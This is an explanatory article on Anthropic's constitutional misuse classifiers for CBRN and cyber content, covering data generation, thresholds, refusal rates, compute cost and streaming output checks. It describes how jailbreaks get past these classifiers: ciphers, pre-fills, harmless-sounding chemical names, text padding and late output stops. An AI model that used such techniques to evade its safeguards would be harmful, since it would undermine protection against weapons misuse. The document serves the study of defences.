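# What papers on AI misuse classifiers disclose: training pipelines, compute overhead and refusal rates

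## What misuse classifiers are and who has published on them

A misuse classifier is an AI model, or a small add-on to one, that scores a conversation for harmful content and can block it. AI companies use these classifiers to stop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping people cause serious harm. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the gravest concern, and cyberattacks are another. The guarded model is the one whose conversations the classifier scores. Much of what the public knows about how much computation these classifiers require and how often they cause refusals comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

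### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers first train the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as for help producing a nerve agent. This mostly works when the request is worded plainly, but it fails much more often against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long text, and others disguise it by changing its style.

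Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the company's first major classifier system, reports a test using 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% of the time with them. The test included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% figure shows how little refusal training protected the model against strong attacks, not how often ordinary harmful requests succeed.

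Later models are still vulnerable to some misuse. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, February 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. In some tests in these settings, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives three reasons against simply giving the guarded model more safety training. Extra safety training can have side effects on the model's performance, makes later patches harder, and complicates an already complicated training process. Engineers can retrain a separate classifier without changing the guarded model. An attacker also has to find a prompt that the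 guarded model will answer and the classifier doesn't flag.

Publications on misuse classifiers present them as one safeguard among several. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes and the designer hopes that they do not line up. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as further layers.

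### Scores, thresholds and errors

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. They write replies one token at a time, and most chatbots stream the reply, showing it to the user as the model produces it. An input classifier scores the user's prompt. An output classifier scores the model's reply as it grows and can stop it partway, but cannot remove text the user has already read. Both kinds of classifier require computation beyond what the guarded model uses.

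The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Consider an invented service that handles 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations in a day:

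| Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 0.01% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 spares 990 harmless users but lets 28 more harmful conversations through. The operator should accept this if the 28 people wanted rude poems, but probably not if they wanted a pathogen. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the operator needs a better classifier to reduce both.

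Because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives. At the lowest threshold, the service blocks 1,098 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmless. This is why Cunningham and colleagues, in the post on re-use, say that performance at low false-positive rates determines whether a classifier is fit for production. They compared their designs at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and gave more weight to the low end than a standard accuracy measure would.

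Another common figure is the refusal rate, the share of all requests, harmful or harmless, that the system blocks. At the middle threshold it is 190 out of 100,100, or 0.19%, nearly double the false-positive rate. The two rates should be closer on real traffic, because harmful requests are probably much rarer there than one in a thousand. The post on re-use treats harmful requests as a negligible fraction of traffic.

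In practice a company may set the false-alarm rate first and then measure how many attacks get through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their first test systems so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It enlarged what it calls the "safety margin", the benign and low-risk cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

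A misuse classifier can flag conversations for human review without blocking them, which makes false positives less harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, right after each reply, writes a short verdict on the conversation, with a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be a problem in a system that cut users off, but here a false positive takes up a reviewer's time and the user still gets the answer. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes, so it is not quite a true-positive rate.

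### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic mainly tries to stop universal jailbreaks, which effectively give a user a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information.

The reasoning starts from an attacker who has no scientific training and wants to make a weapon. A chatbot helps such a novice much only if it meets three conditions. Its answers must be reliable, because the novice cannot check them. It must help with nearly all the distinct problems that come up, because one unsolved step can stop the production process. Its answers must also be more detailed than a textbook overview, so that the novice can follow them. A jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next meets none of these conditions.

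An attack that works on every question is much more dangerous than one that works only on some, because errors compound over a process with many steps. Suppose a novice needs correct answers for ten steps, and an attack gets each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%, and the novice doesn't know which answers are wrong. At 50% per step, the chance is about one in a thousand. Real attackers can ask again and compare answers, so their chances are higher than this.

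The definition also lets testers count how many forbidden questions a jailbreak gets answered. In Anthropic's first contest, attackers had to get detailed answers to ten such questions with one strategy, and later tests used eight. Deciding which jailbreaks count as universal still takes judgement, and the company that decides has an interest in the result. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models. The company had classed a jailbreak that drew a response from the US government as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

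It is less clear how far the novice argument applies outside weapons science, because a skilled hacker can check an answer by running it and may need only one. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, in the Fable 5 post, treats breadth as one of four factors, along with the capability an attacker gains, how easily the technique can be turned into an attack and how easily it can be found. The company can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough.

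### Three requirements and a company policy

Sharma and colleagues set three requirements for a safeguard:

- Robustness: the system must withstand universal jailbreaks.
- Practical viability: it must add little computing cost and delay, let replies stream as before, and seldom block legitimate users.
- Flexibility: developers must be able to adapt it to new kinds of harm and new attacks.

The first two conflict. Anthropic's prototype system held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outsiders, but Anthropic conceded that it refused too many harmless queries and used too much compute. The classifiers are flexible because they are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from the "constitution" in their name, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. When a new danger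 appears, staff can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they did their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public policy that ties the safeguards around a model to what the model can do. One of the policy's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic said in February 2025 that the policy allows it to release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that it hoped classifiers would do this.

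On that account, classifiers are part of what allows Anthropic to sell its strongest models at all. The company may therefore tolerate a good deal of overhead, because part of its choice is between a guarded model and no product. Classifiers have remained central since. The table of contents of one Anthropic risk report lists "real-time classifier guards" first among the measures against chemical and biological misuse of models under its stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a public goal of finding jailbreaks in these guards at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined, which the company says it met in October 2026.

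### The publications

Six publications carry most of the story. The first two are history by now, and the other four come from Anthropic.

- 2022: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a paper on its moderation system, which detects several kinds of undesired content.
- 2023: Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and that other developers can run themselves. Such guard models are still appearing; *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact one that also handles images and multiple languages.
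- January 2025: Sharma and colleagues introduced Constitutional Classifiers, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.
- 2025: Cunningham and colleagues showed in the post on re-use that much cheaper monitors can draw on computation the guarded model has already done.
- January 2026: Cunningham and colleagues combined such monitors with larger classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which also appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
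- October 2026: Zhang and colleagues presented self-assessment.

### Why companies publish this work

A company that describes its safeguards helps attackers a little, and it helps competitors too. Anthropic gives public-spirited reasons for publishing anyway. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people it caught abusing Claude, the company says it has a responsibility to disclose such cases. It hopes that other developers will recognise the same patterns and that governments will see threats more clearly. Its jailbreak severity scale is meant to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing a given jailbreak.

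Anthropic had other reasons to publish. The 2025 announcement invited the public to attack a demonstration system, which gave the company a large body of test data for $55,000 in prizes, and it ended with a job advertisement. The scaling policy also requires the company to write some of these documents, including Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The public version of that report omits proprietary information and details that could help attackers. The post on re-use withholds the true costs of its methods "for commercial reasons" and gives illustrative ones instead.

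The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but came to value them for revealing a lot that the company had no duty to reveal, some of it alarming (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). His praise depends on the presumption that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

The figures also need careful reading because the company has changed how it interprets them. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%, and described both increases as compatible with deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, a team at the same company with some of the same members, presented a system that used less compute and said these increases had limited the earlier system's viability.

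The extra computing that misuse classifiers require costs money, and blocking users loses goodwill and perhaps customers. Anthropic has published figures for compute overhead and refusal rates, but not its models' designs or running costs. It is unclear how much outsiders can learn about the business from these figures.

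## How the training data are generated

A misuse classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. In Anthropic's method, a language model writes many of them from the constitution. Sharma and colleagues first tried an approach that needed no training data, in which they gave ordinary language models written instructions for spotting dangerous conversations and had outside testers attack the result. They then switched to fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning let them repair a weakness by adding examples of it, and a specialised model can be smaller and use less compute.

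### The constitution

The constitution has a harmful list and a harmless list. Sharma and colleagues printed both lists for their chemical-weapons system, the 2025 classifiers built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The harmful list is short. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, a class in the Chemical Weapons Convention that includes nerve agents. It also covers getting round the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The harmless list has more than 100 entries, in three groups:

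| Group | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | The chemistry of baking; school laboratory procedures; very basic or vague information about chemical weapons |
| Harmful topics outside chemistry | Making a fake ID; running a phishing scam; planning an assassination |
| Harmless topics outside chemistry | Reviewing a film; making a sandwich; purifying natural gas |

The list of harmless topics includes assassination because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons misuse, and other safeguards cover assassination. Without such examples, the classifier might learn to block anything sinister, which would add false positives without preventing any more chemical weapons misuse.

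Some harmless entries share their vocabulary with the harmful list. The harmful list includes purification, scaling up production and release systems, while the harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and developing release systems for a computer program. Training on these entries presumably keeps the classifier from treating the words alone as evidence of a weapon.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed with Claude Opus 4. These at first covered only biological weapons. Their constitution adds a middle category, between prohibited and clearly permissible uses, for uses that could be permissible but are relevant to the threat. A language model then generated prompts and replies for all three categories. Anthropic does not say how it labelled the middle category, though that choice affects how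 many legitimate biologists the classifiers block.

### Questions and answers

A helpful-only model, which Anthropic trains to answer everything and uses internally, writes questions that span the categories. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question. An ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of the harmful answers.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so another language model filters out refusals. If a refusal stayed in the data under the label "harmful", the output classifier would learn to treat refusals as harmful. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial but report no experiment without it.

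The pipeline then creates more examples by rewriting the existing ones. It translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation), recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. In the post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues also list ciphers and pre-fills (where the user writes the beginning of the model's reply). The rewriting should preserve the meaning, so that the original label still holds and one harmful question can produce many labelled examples.

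Rewriting a question can garble it, especially when several changes are combined. Sharma and colleagues report checking their test prompts for this by putting each rewritten question to a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and comparing the answer with the answer to the original question. They discarded the prompt if the two answers had too little in common. They do not describe the same check for the training examples, so some of those may be mislabeled.

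Sharma and colleagues treated ciphers more strictly than other ways of disguising harmful content. The instructions they wrapped around each conversation tell the classifier to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. A conversation in which a child invents a secret code with the chatbot therefore counts as harmful. They accepted this because their output classifier received only the reply and could not interpret one written in a code that the user had set up in the prompt.

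### Automated red teaming

The rewriting step relies on attack styles that somebody has already programmed, so Sharma and colleagues also had a model devise new attacks for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They gave a helpful-only model forbidden questions from the synthetic data and descriptions of known techniques. The model outlined a conversation in stages and then wrote the text for each stage, which produced longer and more complex attacks than a single request would. Other helpful-only models judged whether the target system had refused and whether its reply was harmful. Successful attacks went into a pool that supplied the attacking model with examples for its next attempts.

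Training on all the successful attacks made the classifiers refuse too often. Many of the attacks had produced harmful content without answering the question, which added noise to the data. Sharma and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each reply with a helpful-only model's answer to the question asked without the attack, and kept only the attacks that had obtained enough of the same information.

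Each attack that is kept serves as a harmful example. To balance these, a model also writes nearly as many harmless conversations about the same subjects, such as what sarin is or whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless conversations generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

Sharma and colleagues report that using this material improved the prototype system's performance. They left it out of the chemical-weapons system because preliminary experiments had shown that the supposedly benign conversations were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. They published no figures for either finding.

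In principle, examples near the boundary should be the most useful, because they show the classifier where the boundary is, but only if they are labelled correctly. A model asked to write a harmless conversation about nerve agents can easily include chemistry that the constitution forbids, which gives the classifier contradictory training examples. The problem seems to have persisted, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 paper, still lists automated red teaming and targeted examples near the boundary as future ways to improve the training data.

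### Ordinary text

The last part of the training data is a pool of ordinary, harmless text, which should teach the classifier not to interfere with most users. Anthropic collected it from outside contractors and did not train on its users' conversations. For the prototype system, the pool came from preference-modelling datasets, which developers use to teach a model what kinds of reply people prefer.

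Anthropic uses real conversations to measure how often a finished classifier refuses, but not to train it. Keeping users' chats out of the training set helps protect privacy but probably reduces accuracy somewhat, since contractors paid to write queries will not ask quite what millions of users ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

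### Which ingredients matter

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments in which they changed or removed one component, retrained the classifier and compared the results. Robustness here means, roughly, the share of attacks the classifier catches with its threshold set to keep false positives below a fixed limit.

The researchers removed the training examples that came from the harmless constitution but kept the pool of ordinary text. They write that including the harmless examples "improves robustness by over 40%", without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. The effect is large either way. If the full classifier catches 90% of attacks, the one trained without the harmless examples catches less than 50% if the gain is in percentage points, or less than about 64% (90 divided by 1.4) if it is relative. On the relative reading, leaving the examples out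 cuts robustness by at least about 29%, not 40%.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks because they allow the operator to set a lower blocking threshold. Suppose a poorly trained classifier gives school chemistry questions a score of 0.7. The operator has to set the threshold above 0.7 to avoid blocking them, so a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. Training on better harmless examples lowers the scores of the chemistry questions, and the operator can then lower the threshold enough to catch the attack. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but only as a likely one.

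They also removed the three groups of harmless entries one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Even the examples about gardening and fake IDs helped, although the pool of ordinary text stayed in the training data throughout.

In early experiments, the team reduced false positives by repeatedly finding topics that the current classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless constitution and retraining. Anthropic still uses a similar method. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to carve out benign uses in detail, took advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Part of that reduction probably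 came from a decision to permit more, because the first version had deliberately blocked almost all biology.

#### The starting model

A developer has to choose which model to fine-tune. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the same data and training settings:

- a base model, fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text
- a chat model, with further training to be helpful, honest and harmless
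- a helpful-only model

The base model made the best classifier for both inputs and outputs. The researchers think that chat training instills a concept of harm that interferes with the constitution's narrower definition. For example, a chat model may classify all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricts only talk connected with chemical weapons. Helpful-only training also lowered performance, probably for similar reasons.

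The result comes from one small model. The best-performing classifier in the post on re-use started from a chat model, but it was also the largest in the study, so its size may have outweighed a worse starting point.

#### Size, quantity and variety

Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data, and robustness rose consistently with size. They also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on different amounts of data, and more data helped substantially. Finally, they varied the number of transformations (the rewriting methods described above) while using about a quarter of the training text. More transformations generally helped, which suggests that variety in the data helps independently of its volume.

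Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers partly on transformations absent from the training data. On these, performance fell less for larger input classifiers than for smaller ones. The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, and the researchers give two likely reasons. The transformations change only the prompt, which output classifiers never see, so the test was not really unfamiliar to them. The new attacks also tended to garble the guarded model's answers, which made them look suspicious. The output classifiers' good scores are therefore weak evidence that they can handle new kinds of attack.

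More data does not help every kind of classifier. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). They used about 25% of their data and found that adding more did not improve the probe. A probe has far fewer adjustable weights than a language model, so it probably has less to gain from extra examples.

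Between the prototype system and the chemical-weapons system, Sharma and colleagues wrote a new constitution, made the harmless list explicit, chose better training settings, and increased the data and the number of transformations. They also dropped the automated red-teaming data and switched to a smaller model. The ablations support several of these decisions separately but do not explain the whole improvement, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each change contributed.

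### How many examples

The clearest figure for the size of a training set comes from the post on re-use. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude 3.5 models, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. They made one pass through the data, in about 2,200 batches of 32. The dataset was an early version of the one for the 2025 paper, in which Sharma and colleagues do not give the final size. If the final dataset also held 70,000 examples, fewer than 1,400 of them would have been automated red-teaming material.

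Some examples are very long. Sharma and colleagues report excluding those above 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, from their model-size experiments. Long examples matter because some jailbreaks hide a request in a large amount of harmless text.

Half of the prompts in this training set are harmful, but almost none are in real traffic. A classifier trained on this mix will tend to overestimate the probability that an ordinary conversation is harmful, so a real conversation that scores 0.5 usually has a less than even chance of being harmful. This is one reason operators use realistic conversations to set the blocking threshold instead of defaulting to 0.5.

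Doing well on synthetic examples also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch real attackers. Cunningham and colleagues built some classifiers by retraining only the last layers of a large model. On the synthetic data, these made much larger errors than fully retrained classifiers that performed equally well in the final tests. The tests were harder and more varied, and included about 4,000 rewritten dangerous questions, some with unfamiliar transformations, and 2,500 prompts people wrote while attacking an earlier system. A developer who compared designs only by their error on synthetic data could easily have picked the wrong one.

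### Soft labels

Each example in the 2025 pipeline has a hard label of 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), depending on which part of the constitution it came from. For the linear probe in the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues instead used soft labels, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. A larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a probability to each exchange (a prompt and its reply). Training a small model to imitate a larger one in this way is called distillation.

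The standard training loss, binary cross-entropy, works with either kind of label. If q is the label and p is the classifier's prediction, the loss on one example is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when the classifier's prediction equals the label. A hard label of 1 therefore pushes the prediction towards certainty even if the example is ambiguous, while a soft label of 0.6 pushes it towards 0.6. Soft labels could help the small classifier by marking which cases are doubtful and by correcting examples that the pipeline had mislabelled.

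Cunningham and colleagues note that soft and hard labels led to similar performance. Perhaps the hard labels were already good enough, or perhaps a linear probe is too simple to benefit from soft ones. The larger classifier was a Constitutional Classifier, so it was presumably trained on the same kind of data. It could correct an occasional wrong label, but it would tend to repeat any mistake found throughout the dataset.

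The rest of the 2026 method changed less. The team again trained the classifiers on synthetic data, with a constitution that covered CBRN weapons. The exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with its prompt, needed no special training examples. The team gave an input classifier the reply as well as the prompt. The 2025 wrapper may help explain why this worked, since its question already covered both the user's and the AI's turns.

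### What another developer could copy

Sharma and colleagues published enough detail for a competent team to build something similar, but not to reproduce their results. The most practical part is an appendix of "missable tips". In it, they advise developers to remove refusals and off-topic answers, to confirm that each generated attack works on a helpful-only model, and to keep "benign" examples away from the boundary. They also recommend testing combinations of jailbreaks and checking that a new version that is better on average has not become weak against an old attack. They say they have not tested every tip in a controlled experiment. Their ablations support the advice on scale and on the harmless constitution, but the advice on filtering is based mainly on experience.

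| Part of the recipe | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Both lists for the chemical-weapons system | The full lists for the prototype and for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 |
| Questions and answers | The order of the steps | The prompts that generate them, and the finished dataset |
| Transformations | The main types | The complete set, and how often the pipeline applies each |
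| Automated red teaming | The stages, and the prompt that compares answers | The attacks |
| Training | Prompt wrappers and loss functions; batch size and number of passes in the post on re-use | Most other settings, and the size and proportions of the final dataset |

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security. Of the details missing from the table, an attacker would learn most from the complete set of transformations, because it would show which disguises the classifier had never seen. A researcher checking the ablations would need the dataset and training settings, which are also missing. A company building its own classifier could write its own constitution and transformations, but it would also need a capable model that would write the harmful examples.

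The training data need updating after release. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model generate many similar attacks and retrains the classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. The company says this substantially reduces the success of attacks like the original but helps less against other kinds.

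## How the first input and output classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train two language models, the input classifier and the output classifier. Suppose a hotel cleaner asks the chatbot why mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous. The request passes through the 2025 design in four steps:

1. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and gives it a score. If the score is above the input threshold, the system blocks the request.
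2. Otherwise, the guarded model starts to reply.
3. The output classifier scores the reply again after every token.
4. If a score crosses the output threshold, generation stops. If none does, the cleaner gets the full answer.

The researchers chose the two thresholds together, searching for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false positives below fixed limits.

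In the post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues note that a small classifier can check the prompt in parallel with the guarded model, without delaying the first word of the reply. A separate output classifier has to process each token after the guarded model produces it, which adds a delay of at least one classifier pass.

Developers who build on Claude can see when a classifier has stopped a reply. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's current documentation, the reply breaks off with the stop reason "refusal" but arrives as a successful response, not an error. Refusals continue until the developer rephrases or removes the turn that triggered them, or clears the conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. An attacker would keep it, so it matters how early the classifier stops the reply. The same page says that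 customers pay for text already streamed, but pay nothing if the refusal comes before any output.

### The input classifier's single word

The input classifier works by next-token prediction, the task language models learn in pretraining. Sharma and colleagues place the conversation inside a fixed set of instructions, called a wrapper. In the wrapper for the chemical-weapons system, they ask about information useful for causing widespread chemical harm and about ciphers. They also warn that users may hide a request in a mass of harmless text, in fiction or behind substituted words. They tell the classifier to flag anything completely unintelligible, but not to be overzealous. Their example is a cake recipe, which could in principle be a disguised weapon recipe but is harmless if nothing about it looks suspicious.

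The wrapper ends with a question about whether the conversation was harmful, the two permitted answers, and the first words of the answer, "The dialog was". The classifier then has to predict only one token, which is "harmful" in one permitted answer and "not" in the other. The probability it gives to "harmful" can serve as the score. Producing a single token takes little compute. By comparison, an ordinary model produced over 230 tokens on average when the researchers had it reason in writing before judging a prompt.

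### A score for every token

The output classifier has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues gave it a linear value head, which computes a weighted sum, z, of the classifier's internal activations at the latest token. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. The score estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, given the part written so far.

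This arrangement suits streaming because these models' activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) explains that a single pass through a text can therefore give a prediction for every prefix, or opening portion, of the text. The output classifier stores its earlier activations, so it has to process only the new token each time one arrives.

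Sharma and colleagues trained the input and output classifiers in two ways, with a value head and with next-token prediction. Next-token prediction was more accurate for both classifiers, though the gap was smaller for outputs. They suggest that it makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining, and that the wrapper helps by describing the task. A value head also adds new weights, which may overfit the training data. They still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

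Next-token prediction is awkward for streaming because the classifier gives its verdict only after the wrapper's closing question, so the system would have to add that question to the unfinished reply at every check. In the published wrapper for replies, the question and the start of the answer come to 66 words, or perhaps 80 tokens. Claude's replies averaged 607 tokens in the researchers' sample of traffic, so by a rough calculation, checking after each token would add about 49,000 tokens of processing per reply. The value head processes only the 607 tokens of the reply itself.

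An operator could also check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that runs at the end of each sentence, partly because a guard that runs at every token often has to classify incomplete text. The disadvantage is that the system must either hold back each sentence until the guard has checked it or show the user unchecked text.

The output classifier reads only the reply, which greatly reduces the text it has to process, since prompts in the same sample were about 30 times as long as replies. But this means it can't detect codes set up in the prompt, which the input classifier was supposed to block. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers still got through, for instance by having the model use harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals.

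Sharma and colleagues tested each classifier's contribution on a random tenth of the prompts people had written to attack the prototype system. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded with only the input classifier. Because the researchers added it second, these figures do not show how well it would work alone. The success rate was low even without classifiers, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the forbidden questions to get them past the classifiers.

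### Training on unfinished replies

The training labels apply to whole replies, but the value head has to judge prefixes. For a reply of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), Sharma and colleagues minimise this loss:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here p_k is the classifier's prediction after k tokens, and L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss described in the previous section. Summing this loss over all tokens rewards the classifier for predicting the final label as early as it can. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and λ sets its weight. The researchers include this term as regularisation, which should keep the model from losing its general language ability as it learns a narrow task. They do not publish the value of λ.

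The simplest choice for p_k is the score at token k. The alternative is the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. The invented scores below are for a reply of six tokens, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Token | Score | Running maximum | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The token |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The token |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The token |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | The reply stops |
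| 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.72 | Nothing |

In deployment this reply ends at token 4 and cannot restart. If the reply is harmful, the low scores at tokens 5 and 6 make no difference, because the user never sees those tokens. A loss based on the separate scores still penalises them, adding 0.92 for token 5 and 1.61 for token 6 (using natural logarithms). A loss based on the running maximum adds only 0.33 for each.

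If the reply is harmless, the cross-entropy losses for the six tokens add up to 2.5 with separate scores and 4.3 with the running maximum. The larger loss better reflects the harm of a single false alarm, because the user has already lost the rest of the answer when the classifier seems to correct itself after token 4. Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance.

It can also make training unstable. At tokens 5 and 6, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the score at token 4, so that is the only score it can correct. Early in training, when the scores are still mostly noise, a chance peak would receive much of the correction. The researchers therefore changed gradually from one method to the other:

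p_k = (1 − ω) × (score at token k) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through training, ω is ⅔, so the prediction at token 6 is ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅔ × 0.72, or about 0.55.

#### Replies that begin alike

Many harmful and harmless replies start the same way. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that a standard cross-entropy loss pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, even though the opening is harmless.

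The running maximum should reduce this problem. A high score in the opening adds to the loss at every later token of the harmless reply, while a low score adds to the loss of the harmful reply only until the harmful part begins. If the opening is a tokens long, the remainder is b tokens long, and the classifier tells the two replies apart perfectly after the opening, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the score in the opening is a/(2a + b). With an opening of 10 tokens and a remainder of 90, that is about 0.09, well below 0.5. Real training data are messier, but this may partly explain why the running maximum helped.

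Other researchers have tried different solutions. *Kelp* (2025) also starts from whole-reply labels and penalises scores that fall during a reply, but it trains the classifier to score the first few tokens as harmless and only the last few to match the label. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead labels each prefix with an estimate of how harmful its likely continuations are on average. If a tenth of the continuations are harmful, the prefix gets a label of about 0.1.

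An operator can also make the stopping rule less sensitive. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a system that stops only after detecting a chosen number of harmful tokens. If the rule required two, a single false spike would not stop a harmless reply, but the six-token reply in the table would run to the end even if it were harmful.

### Stopping too late

An output classifier fails if it flags a harmful reply only after the user has read the dangerous part. The main automated tests in the 2025 paper mostly scored whole replies, so they could not reliably detect this failure. Sharma and colleagues therefore separately checked 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, using the chemical-weapons system.

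The system blocked 96.70% of the 10,000 attempts. When only the output classifier caught an attack, the researchers cut off the reply at the token whose score first crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared each fragment with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question and judged 117 fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

The percentage is small partly because the 10,000 include attacks that the input classifier stopped before any reply began. Sharma and colleagues do not say how many attacks only the output classifier caught. If there were 1,000, the output classifier acted too late in 11.7% of them.

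If late stops count as failures, they make up at least a quarter of the total. The system left 330 attempts unblocked, some of which may not have produced anything harmful. Adding the 117 late stops raises the maximum failure rate from 3.30% to 4.47%. This is close to the 4.4% success rate that Anthropic announced for attacks on the system, so the announced figure may include late stops, but the paper does not say.

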